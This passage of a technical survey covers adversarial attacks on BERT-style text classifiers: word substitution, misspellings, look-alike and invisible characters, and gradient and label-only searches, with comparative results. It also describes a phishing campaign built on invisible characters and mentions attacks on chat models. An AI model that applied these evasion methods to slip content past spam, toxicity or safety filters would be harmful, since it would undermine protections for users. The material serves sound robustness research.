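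A word that fits the context can still change the meaning of the sentence. If "good" is masked in "the food was good", BERT may well predict "bad", since that sentence is just as natural. If the attack accepts "bad" and the classifier predicts "negative", the classifier is right and the text is not an adversarial example. To exclude such cases, BAE requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.8. It also filters candidates by part of speech, but this filter can't separate "good" from "bad" because both are adjectives.

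*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses BERT to propose replacements for a word while leaving that word visible in the input. If the attack masked "cat" in "I like the cat", BERT could equally well propose "dog". Keeping "cat" visible steers the predictions towards related words. Li, Ma and colleagues found that the predictions still include antonyms, so for sentiment tasks they use a dictionary to remove them.

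The attack runs the masked language model only once, on the original text. This saves time, but the candidates for a later word are based on its original neighbours, even if the attack has already replaced them. Rare words need an extra step because the tokenizer splits them into fragments. The attack combines the predictions for each fragment, which gives 125,000 combinations for a word of three fragments with 50 predictions each, and keeps the most probable ones.

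CLARE, by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, adds two operations to replacement. It can insert a word, as in changing "I recommend" to "I highly recommend", or merge two neighbouring words into one, as in changing "New York" to "York". It uses a small version of RoBERTa to fill the masked position, and its candidate set is

Z = { z : p(z | masked text) > k and Sim(x, x_z) > ℓ }

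where x_z is the text with z filled in. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) gives CLARE's thresholds as k = 0.005 and ℓ = 0.7. Since the probabilities sum to one, at most 199 tokens can exceed 0.005. For every position, CLARE finds the replacement, insertion or merger that most lowers the probability of the correct label. It then applies these edits in order, starting with the most damaging, until the label changes. Merging could also turn "not good" into "good", and only the similarity threshold might prevent that.

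### How these attacks compare with TextFooler

BERT-Attack reduced BERT's accuracy to 5.1% on Yelp, 11.4% on IMDB and 10.6% on AG News, about two points lower than TextFooler in each case. Its main advantage was that it changed fewer words and made fewer queries. It changed 4.1% of the words on Yelp, 4.4% on IMDB and 15.4% on AG News, using 273, 454 and 213 queries per text, respectively. On IMDB it took 16 seconds per text, compared with 42 for TextFooler.

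BAE's results are less clear. The table shows BERT's accuracy on three review datasets and on TREC, where the classifier sorts questions by type.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | BAE, replacing only | BAE, inserting only | BAE, replacing and then inserting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 95.0% | 27.0% | 31.0% | 25.0% | 12.0% |
| IMDB | 85.0% | 32.0% | 46.0% | 31.0% | 16.0% |
| MR | 85.3% | 30.7% | 44.1% | 32.1% | 19.2% |
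| TREC | 97.6% | 42.8% | 37.2% | 32.2% | 20.2% |

BAE is clearly a stronger attack than TextFooler when it can insert words as well as replace them. When it could only replace words, it was weaker than TextFooler against BERT on six of seven datasets. Garg and Ramakrishnan state that every form of BAE keeps the text more similar to the original than TextFooler does, but in their own results for BERT, the replacement-only form kept it less similar on five of the seven datasets.

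The BAE paper suggests that its replacement attack is weak against BERT classifiers because the classifier and the masked language model started from the same weights, so words that the masked model rates as likely may barely change the classifier's output. In support of this, BAE's replacements beat TextFooler's in 13 of 14 tests on recurrent and convolutional networks, which share no weights with BERT. But BERT-Attack also uses BERT against BERT, and it did better than TextFooler, so shared weights can't be enough to make an attack weak.

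Frequency might also matter. Lu and colleagues found that adversarial examples usually contain rarer word sequences than the originals, and a masked language model tends to propose common ones.

Li, Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 texts per dataset, each at most 100 tokens long, to compare CLARE with the other attacks. Perplexity is higher when a language model, here GPT-2, assigns a text a lower probability, so a lower value suggests more fluent writing. The original AG News texts had a perplexity of 63.

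| Attack | Yelp, success rate | Yelp, words changed | AG News, success rate | AG News, words changed | AG News, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 77.0% | 16.6% | 56.1% | 23.3% | 331 |
| TextFooler with a language-model filter | 34.0% | 17.4% | 23.1% | 21.9% | 145 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.8% | 10.7% | 63.4% | 7.9% | 91 |
| CLARE | 79.7% | 10.3% | 79.1% | 6.1% | 86 |

The second row shows the effect of a filter that Li, Zhang and colleagues added to TextFooler to reject candidate words that don't fit the sentence. TextFooler's success rate fell by more than half, so much of its success had come from ill-fitting words. CLARE produces more fluent text than TextFooler and still succeeds more often, partly because it can insert and merge words as well as replace them. Perplexity can't detect a reversed meaning, though, since "the food was bad" is fluent, and only human raters can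 settle whether the label is still correct.

The same attack also produces very different figures in different papers. For TextFooler against BERT on IMDB, Jin and colleagues report 13.6% accuracy under attack, while Garg and Ramakrishnan report 32%. Nguyen and Luu's result differs even more from that of Lu and colleagues. The papers used different classifiers and constraints, so a difference of a few points between two papers is not evidence that one attack is stronger.

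### Choosing a search method

Yoo and colleagues removed this problem by holding the candidate set and constraints fixed while they changed the search. They compared five methods:

- Ranked greedy search replaces words in order of importance, as TextFooler does.
- Full greedy search tries every replacement of every word at each step, and keeps the best.
- Beam search does the same but keeps the best b texts at each step.
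- A genetic algorithm maintains a population of altered texts. In each round it mixes the replacements of two "parents", favouring parents with higher scores, and then changes one random word in the result.
- Particle swarm search also maintains a population. Each text moves towards the best version it has had so far and the best that any text in the population has reached.

The table gives success rates against BERT, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets. HowNet is a dictionary that labels words with basic units of meaning.

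| Search | Yelp, word vectors | Yelp, HowNet | MR, HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked greedy (by deletion) | 33.7% (189) | 91.9% (364) | 53.6% (59) |
| Full greedy | 39.5% (810) | 93.2% (3,668) | 78.6% (214) |
| Beam, b = 8 | 42.7% (5,546) | 95.6% (19,810) | 81.2% (632) |
| Genetic | 37.6% (5,098) | 89.3% (11,015) | 80.0% (1,670) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 96.6% (62,346) | 82.4% (2,039) |

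On Yelp, the candidate set affects the success rate far more than the search method does. Switching from word vectors to HowNet raises every success rate by about 50 points or more, whereas the gap between the best and worst search methods is only 14 points with word vectors and 7 with HowNet. One reason is that Yoo and colleagues required a word similarity of at least 0.9 for the word vectors but set no such minimum for HowNet. TextFooler's original results correspond to a success rate of 93% on Yelp, but essentially the same search achieves 34% with these stricter constraints.

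The best search method depends on the length of the text. For a text of W words with up to T possible replacements per word, ranked greedy search needs about W × T queries in the worst case, and full greedy search needs about W² × T. A review ten times as long therefore needs ten times as many queries with ranked greedy search and a hundred times as many with full greedy search. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for a sentence or two and ranked greedy search for anything longer than a few sentences. They recommend particle swarm search only when the number of queries doesn't matter. With one extreme case excluded, particle swarm search used 6.3 times as many queries as beam search for an average gain of 1.2% in success.

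#### Genetic and swarm attacks

The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues (2018) did worse than TextFooler in Li, Ma and colleagues' comparison, but it also searched a smaller set of substitutions. It left BERT with an accuracy of 31.0% on Yelp after 6,137 queries per text, while TextFooler reduced accuracy to 6.6% with far fewer. *TextAttack* (2020) lists the genetic attack's settings as at most eight candidates per word, of which a language model keeps four, and changes to no more than 20% of the words. When the search methods were given the same set of substitutions, Yoo and colleagues found that the genetic search succeeded more often than ranking by deletion in eight of nine tests on BERT. However, it beat beam search in only 1 of 15 tests across both of their networks and usually needed more queries.

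*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) introduced particle swarm search and the use of HowNet to find candidate replacements. HowNet describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 basic units of meaning, called sememes. The attack may replace one word with another if a sense of one has exactly the same sememes as a sense of the other. This gives more candidates than a thesaurus, which often has no synonyms for proper nouns, for example.

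The search starts with 60 copies of the text, each with one random replacement, and runs for up to 20 rounds. Early on, a text is more likely to move towards its own best version. That probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2 over the rounds, while the probability of moving towards the best text in the population rises from 0.2 to 0.8. After each move, the text receives another random replacement with probability

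P = max(0, 1 − 2m)

where m is the share of words that already differ from the original. Once half the words have changed, these random replacements stop.

In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) presented GAversary, a genetic attack that randomly picks which words to replace instead of ranking them. To find candidates, it hides the word, uses up to four words on either side to estimate a vector for the gap, and looks for the nearest word vectors. It then keeps the candidate that most damages the prediction. Singh and colleagues compared GAversary with BAE and with A2T, which ranks words by gradient.

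| Dataset and attack on BERT | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR (84.2% clean), A2T | 59.8% | 12.0% | 18 |
| MR, BAE | 36.5% | 13.7% | 63 |
| MR, GAversary | 19.5% | 20.7% | 133 |
| AG News (95.1% clean), A2T | 82.9% | 7.7% | 27 |
| AG News, BAE | 81.6% | 7.3% | 123 |
| AG News, GAversary | 73.2% | 12.3% | 218 |

GAversary lowered accuracy the most, but it was also the least constrained. It has no part-of-speech or sentence-similarity constraint, and it changed about one and a half times as many words as BAE. Some of its replacements are plainly wrong, such as "per" for "the". The comparison therefore varies both the set of permitted changes and the search method, which Yoo and colleagues had warned against. It also leaves out TextFooler, beam search and particle swarm search. In 2019, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy to 11.5% on MR while changing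 16.7% of the words, and to 12.5% on AG News. The classifiers were not identical, but these figures don't suggest that the newer attack is stronger.

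## Attacks on characters, encodings and tokens

An attacker who replaces a word has to find another that means nearly the same. Misspelling the word is easier, because readers can usually still tell which word was intended. An encoder has more trouble because it receives tokens rather than letters, and one wrong letter can change which tokens the tokenizer produces.

### How one letter changes the tokens

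BERT's tokenizer finds the longest entry in its vocabulary that matches the start of a word, cuts it off, and repeats this with the remaining letters. Suppose that the vocabulary contains "delicious", "deli", "##co" and "##ius", where ## marks a piece that continues a word, and that no longer piece fits. Swapping two letters of "delicious" then has this effect:

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| the soup was delicious | the, soup, was, delicious |
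| the soup was delicoius | the, soup, was, deli, ##co, ##ius |

This example uses an invented vocabulary but follows BERT's tokenization procedure. The encoder starts from three vectors instead of one. It learned the vector for "deli" from texts about shops and sandwiches, and the other two fragments occur in many unrelated words.

The later layers can sometimes reconstruct a word from its fragments. They do this routinely for correctly spelled words that are too rare to have their own vocabulary entry, because the fragments of those words often appear together in the training texts. "Deli", "##co" and "##ius" will hardly ever have appeared together, so the misspelling is an extreme case of the rare word sequences that Lu and colleagues found in adversarial examples.

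Older networks with a vocabulary of whole words fail in a simpler way, because they give every word outside the vocabulary the same "unknown" vector. All misspellings of "delicious" therefore become the same input. Consistent with this, Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) found in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* that the kind of misspelling made little difference to such a network. A subword model can split "delicoius" and "delicius" into different fragments with different effects, so an attacker can benefit from searching for the most damaging misspelling.

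### Swaps, deletions and insertions

DeepWordBug, a score-based attack by Gao and colleagues, first ranks the words by importance, for instance by replacing each with the "unknown" token and recording how the prediction changes. It then misspells the highest-ranked words in one of four ways. "Computer" can become "Comptuer" (two neighbouring letters swapped), "Computnr" (a letter substituted), "Compter" (a letter deleted) or "Comnputer" (a letter inserted). The attack picks the letter at random and does not compare alternatives.

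With up to 30 character edits per text, Gao and colleagues' DeepWordBug attack reduced the accuracy of a word-level recurrent network on AG News from 90.5% to 21.3% with the best ranking method. The accuracy of a character-level convolutional network fell from 90.0% to 30.8%. They did not test any transformers. The limit of 30 edits is high for AG News items, which average about 41 words, because at one edit per word it allows an attacker to misspell nearly three quarters of an average item. In spam emails, which average 190 words, 30 edits can misspell 16% of the words.

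Short words are often one letter away from another word, as "not" is from "now", so misspelling one can change the correct label. The case for misspelling as an attack depends on the claim that it rarely produces a different real word. Gao and colleagues argue that there are about 8 billion possible strings of seven letters, while a dictionary often has no more than 50,000 words, but they treat a misspelling as a random string.

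TextBugger, which Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, introduced, tries several changes to each important word and keeps the one that most lowers the probability of the correct label. It has five to choose from:

- inserting a space, as in "f oolish"
- deleting a letter other than the first or last, as in "folish"
- swapping two neighbouring letters inside the word, as in "fooilsh"
- substituting a similar-looking character or a neighbour on the keyboard, as in "fo0lish"
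- replacing the whole word with one of its five nearest neighbours among static word vectors, as in "silly"

For long texts, the attack classifies each sentence separately and starts with those that most strongly support the predicted label. It fails if the similarity between the original and altered texts, measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder, falls to 0.8.

Li, Ji and colleagues ran TextBugger against ten sentiment classifiers, most of them commercial services. On IMDB, its success rate ranged from 65.7% to 100%, and it changed between 1.2% and 8.9% of the words. It succeeded on every text against the Microsoft and Amazon services of the time. In a separate test, readers still correctly recognised 94.9% of the altered texts.

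*ReinforceBug* (2021) disputes that the changes are so slight. In its tests, TextBugger altered more than 59% of the words on average, including nearly 98% of the web addresses in a collection of tweets. Unlike a misspelled word, which a reader can guess, a misspelled address no longer leads to the same page. *ReinforceBug* therefore calls TextBugger's success rate an overestimate. It also presents a competing attack that succeeds less often than TextBugger, so it has a reason to stress text quality.

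### Searching for the most damaging character

Neither of these attacks examines every possible edit, because there are too many. In a sentence of 100 characters, an edit can change any character or insert one in any of the 101 gaps, which gives 201 positions. With an alphabet of 70 characters, each position has up to 71 options (the 70 characters, or nothing), so there are up to 14,271 texts to try for a single edit and roughly 200 million for two.

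Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, reduce this number in their attack, Charmer. It works as follows:

1. It puts a space at each of the 201 positions in turn (or removes the space that is already there) and measures how far the classifier's scores move towards a wrong label.
2. It keeps the 20 positions where the effect was largest.
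3. It tries every option at those 20 positions and keeps the most damaging text.
4. If the label is still correct, it starts again from the altered text, up to a limit of 10 edits, or 20 on AG News.

In the example, one round takes 201 + 20 × 71 = 1,621 queries instead of 14,271. A faster version keeps only the best position and needs 272 queries. Charmer rescores the positions after each edit, so it can account for how the edits interact, which TextFooler's fixed ranking does not.

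Abad Rocamora and colleagues also ran the older attacks on fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, including a slower character search that Pruthi and colleagues proposed in 2019. The table gives success rates and, in the last two columns, the average number of character edits needed to turn the original text into the altered one.

| Attack | AG News, BERT | AG News, RoBERTa | SST-2, BERT | SST-2, RoBERTa | Edits, AG News, BERT | Edits, SST-2, BERT |
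|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 60.5% | 56.8% | 81.4% | 84.3% | 11.8 | 3.7 |
| TextBugger | 50.9% | 51.2% | 68.5% | 61.1% | 19.8 | 6.0 |
| TextFooler | 79.0% | 84.5% | 95.2% | 95.0% | 53.2 | 17.2 |
| Pruthi and colleagues' search | 90.0% | 88.9% | 90.9% | 92.9% | 6.3 | 2.2 |
| Charmer, fast version | 95.9% | 91.9% | 100% | 99.4% | 4.9 | 1.7 |
| Charmer | 98.5% | 96.9% | 100% | 99.5% | 3.7 | 1.5 |

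Pre-training on subwords does not protect an encoder from spelling errors chosen to mislead it. Charmer succeeded on at least 96% of the texts in each of these tests and did about as well on three further sentence-pair tasks. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues limited it to one edit, it still flipped BERT's label on 64% of the SST-2 sentences that BERT had classified correctly. Random typing errors would do much less damage, since almost all of the 14,271 possible edits are less harmful than the one the search selects.

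DeepWordBug beats TextBugger here, the reverse of what Li, Ji and colleagues found on commercial services. TextBugger's similarity threshold may account for some of the difference. On AG News, its altered texts averaged a similarity of 0.90 to the originals, compared with 0.78 for DeepWordBug. Each attack ran with its default settings, so the comparison has the same problem that Yoo and colleagues identified for word-replacement attacks.

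Charmer changes between one and four characters per text on average, and the altered texts have high similarity scores of 0.90 on SST-2 and 0.95 on AG News. Abad Rocamora and colleagues accept edits that destroy the meaning of a word as long as the sentence keeps its overall meaning, but a short review with a single word of praise may not keep its meaning if that word is lost. They also found that a spelling corrector in front of BERT stopped the attack only when the attack had to follow extra rules, such as leaving the first and last letters of each word unchanged.

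### Letters that look alike

People who post insults often write "!d10t" to get past a filter. In *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) automated this with a program called VIPER. It replaces each character in a text with probability p, choosing from up to 20 visually similar characters. It uses no information about the target classifier and sends it no queries.

Eger and colleagues compared three ways of defining "visually similar" characters. The easiest set gives each letter a single replacement, the same letter with an accent, such as "ĉ" for "c". The second uses the official Unicode names to find all variants of a letter. The third draws each character as a 24-by-24-pixel image and looks for the closest images. This method sometimes picks a different letter, such as "b" for "h", and *Visual Attack and Defense on Text* (2020) notes that many of the neighbours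 it finds for "Q" do not look like a "Q" at all.

Six people tried to recover the original sentences. They got at least 93% of the characters right in every condition, even with 80% of the characters replaced. Accents made almost no difference: the readers restored 75% of the accented sentences perfectly and 72.5% of the unaltered ones. (By the share of wrong characters, the accented sentences came out slightly worse, perhaps because more of them happened to contain quotation marks, which people often copied wrongly.)

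For classification, Eger and colleagues used toxic comments and a network built on a version of ELMo, not on a transformer. They measured performance by ROC AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The score fell by 30% only when VIPER replaced 90% of the characters. Performance fell far more on other tasks. Part-of-speech taggers, for example, lost over 40% of their accuracy when VIPER replaced 40% of the characters. A comment can be toxic because of one word, and the classifier averages over all the words, so it can miss many of them and still be right.

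However, averages over random changes understate what an attacker could do. In one comment, changes that included the main insult cut the toxicity score (a sum of six probabilities) from 3.29 to 0.11, whereas altering "he" in another comment had little effect. When 10% of characters were replaced at random, the score fell for 24.1% of toxic comments. In more than half of those comments, the altered words included at least one from a list of 20 offensive terms. The 24.1% is not comparable with the success rates in the table above, because a lower score is a weaker result than a wrong label.

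It is also uncertain how far these results apply to BERT. ELMo builds each word's vector from its characters and has no subword vocabulary, so an unusual letter does not break a word into fragments. In BERT, a character missing from the vocabulary turns the whole word into the "unknown" token, which should do more harm. However, the uncased version of BERT removes accents before it splits words, so the easiest of the three sets would have no effect on it. A Cyrillic "а" substituted for a Latin "a" would remain.

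### Changes that no reader can see

The Cyrillic and Latin letters look the same in most fonts, but a computer stores them as different numbers. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, base a whole group of attacks on such differences between the stored text and the displayed one. There are four kinds:

- Look-alikes (homoglyphs) replace a letter with one from another alphabet.
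- Invisible characters have no width, so they can sit inside a word without showing.
- Directionality characters make a display show letters in a different order from the stored one. They exist for languages such as Arabic and Hebrew.
- Deletion characters make some displays erase the letter before them, although the letter remains in the stored text.

These attacks avoid the main weakness of misspelling because a person still reads exactly the original text, so the true label cannot change unless someone inspects the stored characters.

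*Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) applied Boucher and colleagues' method to a BERT classifier in a system that checks claims against evidence. The attack uses differential evolution, a search method similar to the one used in genetic attacks on words, to find the characters and positions that most reduce the score of the correct prediction within a limit on the number of changes. The altered characters became "unknown" tokens or the wrong subwords. The changes were often in names and main verbs, which matter most for whether the evidence supports a claim.

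The tokenizer determines which character changes reach the encoder. BERT's released tokenizer, for example, removes invisible formatting characters before it splits words, so a word with a zero-width space inside it becomes whole again. But letters that the attacker stored in a different order stay that way after the directionality characters are removed, and a letter that a deletion character hid from the reader remains in the text. Other tokenizers, such as RoBERTa's, work on the underlying bytes and keep the invisible characters.

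### Invisible characters in phishing mail

Criminals used invisible characters before researchers studied them as attacks on learned classifiers. *Fall of Giants* (2021), which identified 24 zero-width characters suitable for such attacks, cites a phishing method from late 2018 that placed zero-width characters inside web addresses to get past Office 365. Microsoft's *Trend spotting email techniques* (2021) describes several campaigns that used invisible characters to break up keywords in email subjects or bodies.

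A much larger case became public in September 2026. Microsoft (2026) had written a search rule for emails containing characters from the Unicode Tags block, 128 mostly invisible characters that had become known as a way to hide instructions for AI assistants. The first version of the rule also matched the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain the same characters. After the flags were excluded, most remaining matches were harmless.

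The rule matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. The new messages mostly offered business loans and came from about 150 sender domains. The ones that Microsoft examined held no hidden instructions. The sender had placed one invisible character inside words such as "funding", so that a program would read "fun", an unexpected character and "ding", while the recipient saw the ordinary word. Weekday volumes reached 2.37 million, then fell by about 80% by late March and dropped sharply again after 15 May. (Microsoft gives both 11 and 26 February as the peak, as TNW's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word* points out.)

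These counts show that someone used the method on a very large scale. They do not measure how often it fooled a learned classifier, because the rule counts every message containing the characters, including those a filter caught. Microsoft says only that the characters may affect the tokens, since a filter may remove them before the tokenizer runs.

Microsoft also reports that protections that did not depend on detecting the invisible characters flagged over 99% of the messages. TNW concludes that the evasion failed, which is fair for the mail filter as a whole. But those protections include sender reputation and web address checks as well as learned text classifiers, and Microsoft gives no separate figure for the classifiers. They could have missed many of the messages without much effect on the total.

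The closest evidence to a direct test came from ActiveCampaign, the marketing company whose platform the sender had used. It told Microsoft that its own moderation system classifies a message the same way with or without the invisible characters. The company gave no numbers, and it has an interest in making this claim.

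## Searching with gradients, with labels only, or on a substitute model

Most of the attacks described so far use the probabilities that a classifier returns to measure how far each edit has moved the text towards a wrong label. An attacker with the model's weights can instead estimate the effect of every possible replacement at once. An attacker who sees only labels learns very little from an edit that doesn't flip the label. An attacker who can't query the classifier at all has to attack another model and hope that the altered text also fools the target.

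### Estimating the effect of a replacement

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, introduced the estimate behind most gradient attacks on text. Let J be the classifier's loss, which rises as the probability of the correct label falls, and let e_w be the input vector of the token w. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient g, which records how fast J changes with each number in e_w. For a small step Δ,

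J(e_w + Δ) ≈ J(e_w) + Δ · g

Replacing w with another token w′ is the step Δ = e_w′ − e_w, so the estimated change in the loss is

(e_w′ − e_w) · g

The same backward pass supplies a gradient for every position. Multiplying each gradient by the table of token vectors scores every token in the vocabulary as a replacement at that position. For a 20-token sentence and BERT's vocabulary, this covers about 600,000 possible replacements, whereas a score-based attack would need one query for each.

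As an invented example, suppose that "love" has the vector (1, 0) and that the loss depends on the vector (a, b) at that position as J = 1.2 − a + 2b − 2b². The gradient at "love" is then (−1, 2). For "like", with the vector (0.6, 0.1), the estimate is (−0.4, 0.1) · (−1, 2) = 0.6. The last column uses the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability.

| Token | Vector | Estimated change in loss | Actual change | Probability of the correct label |
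|---|---|---|---|---|
| love (original) | (1.0, 0.0) | | | 0.82 |
| cherish | (0.9, 1.0) | 2.1 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| like | (0.6, 0.1) | 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| adore | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.54 |

The estimate is accurate for "like" and "adore", which are close to "love", but far too high for "cherish". The loss rises and then falls toward "cherish", which the gradient at the starting point doesn't capture. An attack that relied on the estimate would choose "cherish" and fail, although "like" flips the label.

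The estimate also treats each replacement separately, so two that each look harmful may cancel out when combined. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore recalculate the gradient after every edit and use beam search. The formula works only when one token replaces one token, so it can't score a new word that splits into more tokens than the old one.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip mainly on a character-level network, not on a contextual encoder. The attack could change up to 10% of the characters in each AG News item. It succeeded on more than 90% of the items, even when success required the network to be at least 90% confident in the wrong label. With a 50% confidence threshold, it changed 4.2% of the characters on average.

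Replacing whole words was much harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only replacements with the same part of speech as the original word and a similarity to it above 0.8. Using one or two replacements per sentence, they found adversarial versions of only 2% of the film-review sentences that a convolutional network had classified correctly. Gradients make the search faster, but it can still find only adversarial examples that the limits allow. *OutFlip* (2021) applies the same estimate to whole words, with similar limits, to generate sentences outside the categories a classifier was trained on.

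Greedy coordinate gradient search, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023 for attacks on chat models, corrects the estimate by checking it. Applied to a classifier, each round has three steps:

1. It uses the gradient to list the most promising replacements at each position.
2. It runs the classifier on a random sample of the texts that differ by one listed replacement, and measures the actual loss.
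3. It keeps the text with the highest loss and calculates a new gradient there.

In the example, an attacker who checked all three candidates would reject "cherish" and select "like". Checking 100 candidates takes 100 forward passes, compared with 600,000 for an exhaustive search. The original method optimises a string of added tokens and does not require them to make sense. To preserve the meaning of an existing text, an attacker has to restrict the candidates to suitable synonyms.

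### Optimising a distribution over tokens

Instead of jumping from token to token, an attack can move gradually through mixtures of tokens. GBDA, which Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, introduced, gives each position a probability for every token in the vocabulary. If πᵢ holds the probabilities at position i, the network receives the weighted average

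e(πᵢ) = Σⱼ (πᵢ)ⱼ e(j)

where e(j) is the vector of token j. In the example above, a mixture of 70% "love" and 30% "like" has the vector (0.88, 0.03). No real token has that vector, but the attack can raise the share of "like" a little at a time and follow the gradient as it does so.

The probabilities come from a matrix Θ with one row per position in the text and one column per token in the vocabulary. With BERT's vocabulary, a text of 50 tokens needs about 1.5 million entries. Each row starts with 12 or 15 for the original token and zero for all the others, which gives the original token a probability of 84% or 99%.

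A mixture that fools the classifier is useless if no actual text does. To reduce this risk, GBDA adds random noise to Θ and divides the sum by a temperature T before applying the softmax, a method known as Gumbel-softmax. At a low temperature, each draw puts nearly all its weight on one token, so the network mostly sees inputs close to real texts. The attack then adjusts Θ to minimise the average of

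max(φ_y − max_{k≠y} φ_k + κ, 0) + λ₁ · (unlikelihood of the text) + λ₂ · (1 − similarity)

Here φ_k is the classifier's score for label k before the softmax, and y is the correct label. The first term is zero only when a wrong label's score exceeds the correct label's by at least κ. A language model computes the second term, and the third compares contextual embeddings of the original and altered texts. After 100 steps, the attack draws up to 100 texts from the distribution and stops at the first one the classifier mislabels.

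GBDA reduced BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5% on AG News, from 97.3% to 4.7% on Yelp and from 93.0% to 3.0% on IMDB, taking about 20 seconds per text. These accuracies are lower than those under TextFooler and BERT-Attack, but GBDA only penalizes dissimilarity from the original text and sets no strict limit on it. One successful attack changes accession talks with Turkey into accession talks with Barcelona. Another, on a task of classifying whether one sentence contradicts another, replaces "no assigned value" with "varying assigned value". That removes the contradiction, so the classifier's change of answer was correct.

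GBDA can replace tokens but can't insert or delete them. It also produces tokens, while most classifiers take ordinary text, and the tokenizer may split that text into different tokens. For example, "jui" and "cy" become "juicy", which the tokenizer splits into "juic" and "y". Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues found that this affected about 2% of tokens and rarely made the attack fail.

Other papers have reused the relaxation. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) uses it to search for replacement word fragments, with penalties for changing a word's appearance and length. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses a version without noise to calculate how changes in the input affect the embeddings of FinBERT, a BERT model for financial text.

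### Starting from the wrong side of the boundary

TextFooler's first step, ranking words by importance, fails when the attacker sees only labels. Deleting one word usually leaves the label unchanged, so nearly every word appears equally unimportant. Label-only attacks avoid this problem by starting with a heavily altered text that the classifier gets wrong and then making it more like the original.

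*TextDecepter* (2020) claims to be the first label-only attack on text classifiers, as does a paper published four months later, by Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*. Most later attacks follow the second paper's method:

1. The attack replaces words with random synonyms until the label changes. It gives up on a text after replacing 30% of the words.
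2. It restores original words one by one, starting with those that most increase the similarity to the original text, and stops before the label would change back.
3. It looks for closer synonyms for the words that are still different.

Suppose the attack starts from the earlier review, "The service was slow but the soup was delicious", with the 30% limit relaxed because the text is so short. Random replacement might produce "The assistance was sluggish but the chowder was scrumptious", which the classifier labels negative. Restoring "service" and "slow" leaves the label negative, so the attack keeps both original words. Restoring either "soup" or "delicious" would turn it positive, so "chowder" and "scrumptious" stay. The attack then replaces "chowder" with "broth", which is closer to "soup", and the label is still negative. The final text is the same as TextFooler's, but the attack reaches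 it without using the classifier's probabilities.

For the third step, Maheshwary and colleagues use a genetic algorithm that maximises similarity instead of damage. It keeps 30 texts for up to 100 rounds and discards any that the classifier labels correctly. On IMDB, random replacement alone changed 20.1% of the words. Restoring original words reduced this to 6.0%, and the genetic algorithm reduced it to 3.1%.

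The complete attack reduced BERT's accuracy on AG News to 5.8%, compared with 12.5% for TextFooler, and changed 12.2% of the words instead of 22.0%. These results don't show that probabilities are useless to an attacker. Maheshwary and colleagues do not report how many queries their attack used, and changing one word in one of the 30 texts can take up to 50 queries. Their attack also maximises sentence similarity but sets no minimum, whereas TextFooler rejects any candidate below a minimum similarity.

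### Using fewer queries

Later work has mostly tried to make the third step more efficient. TextHoaxer and LeapAttack, both from 2022, represent the replacements as movements of word vectors. TextHoaxer optimises a matrix of these movements, penalising large changes and changes to many words. LeapAttack moves the text close to the decision boundary, estimates a gradient there from the labels of nearby texts, and then looks for real words in that direction.

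Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *HQA-Attack* that such estimates are unreliable and waste queries. After restoring each original word, their attack recalculates which one to restore next, since every change affects the value of the next. To improve a remaining replacement, it first picks the best of a few random synonyms that keep the wrong label. It then measures how other synonyms change the sentence similarity. It averages the differences between their word vectors, weighted by those changes, to get a direction that should raise similarity. Finding this direction takes no queries because the attacker can calculate similarity on their own computer, but the first pick and the final choice of word still need labels from the target.

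Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, object that all these attacks are greedy. Once an attack has restored a word or settled on a synonym, it rarely reconsiders, and this can rule out better combinations. LBA instead changes one random position at a time and may return to a position it has already changed. Before spending a query, it scores the new text by

π(x′) = A(x′) · Q(x′, x)

where A measures how often changes at that position have appeared in earlier successes and Q combines similarity to the original with fluency. A text with a higher score than the current one is more likely to receive a query, but a lower-scoring text sometimes gets one too, so the search can escape a dead end.

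The table shows how many words each attack changed in BERT's input under different query limits. Within each column, all five attacks have the same success rate, presumably because they use the same random start and the later steps only improve a text that already fools the classifier.

| Attack | AG News, 100 queries | AG News, 300 queries | IMDB, 400 queries | IMDB, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
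| Success rate, all five | 78.0% | 87.7% | 87.3% | 93.3% |
| Maheshwary and colleagues, words changed | 39.3% | 29.0% | 22.9% | 18.8% |
| TextHoaxer, words changed | 25.4% | 17.7% | 14.1% | 8.8% |
| LeapAttack, words changed | 31.8% | 15.8% | 19.9% | 9.3% |
| HQA-Attack, words changed | 33.7% | 14.9% | 17.9% | 10.1% |
| LBA, words changed | 14.3% | 12.7% | 4.2% | 3.7% |

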